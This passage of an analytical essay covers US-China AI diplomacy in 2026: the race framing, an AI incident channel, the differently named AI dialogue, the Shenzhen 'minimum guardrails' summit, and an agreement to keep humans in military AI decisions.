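Talk of a race may also make it harder for the two governments to cooperate. The best testimony is still a remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai in 2025, that America's race language had made things harder for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. But the remark was about a debate within China, and the two governments later held talks.

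Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

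The two governments described the agreement in different words. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the American one, uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", therefore doesn't prove that Beijing now shares American beliefs about superintelligence.

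Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials had been preparing for China to retaliate. But the two leaders agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but did not explain what it meant.

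Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is broader than the understanding Xi reached with Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the new agreement would work.

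The talks went ahead despite the chip controls, although Xiang's criticism of Amodei might have suggested they wouldn't. The controls may still have limited what the talks could achieve. Amodei needs Beijing to accept some limits on how fast its companies improve their models, and to let outsiders check that they comply. Neither government announced any such limits or checks in Washington or Shenzhen.
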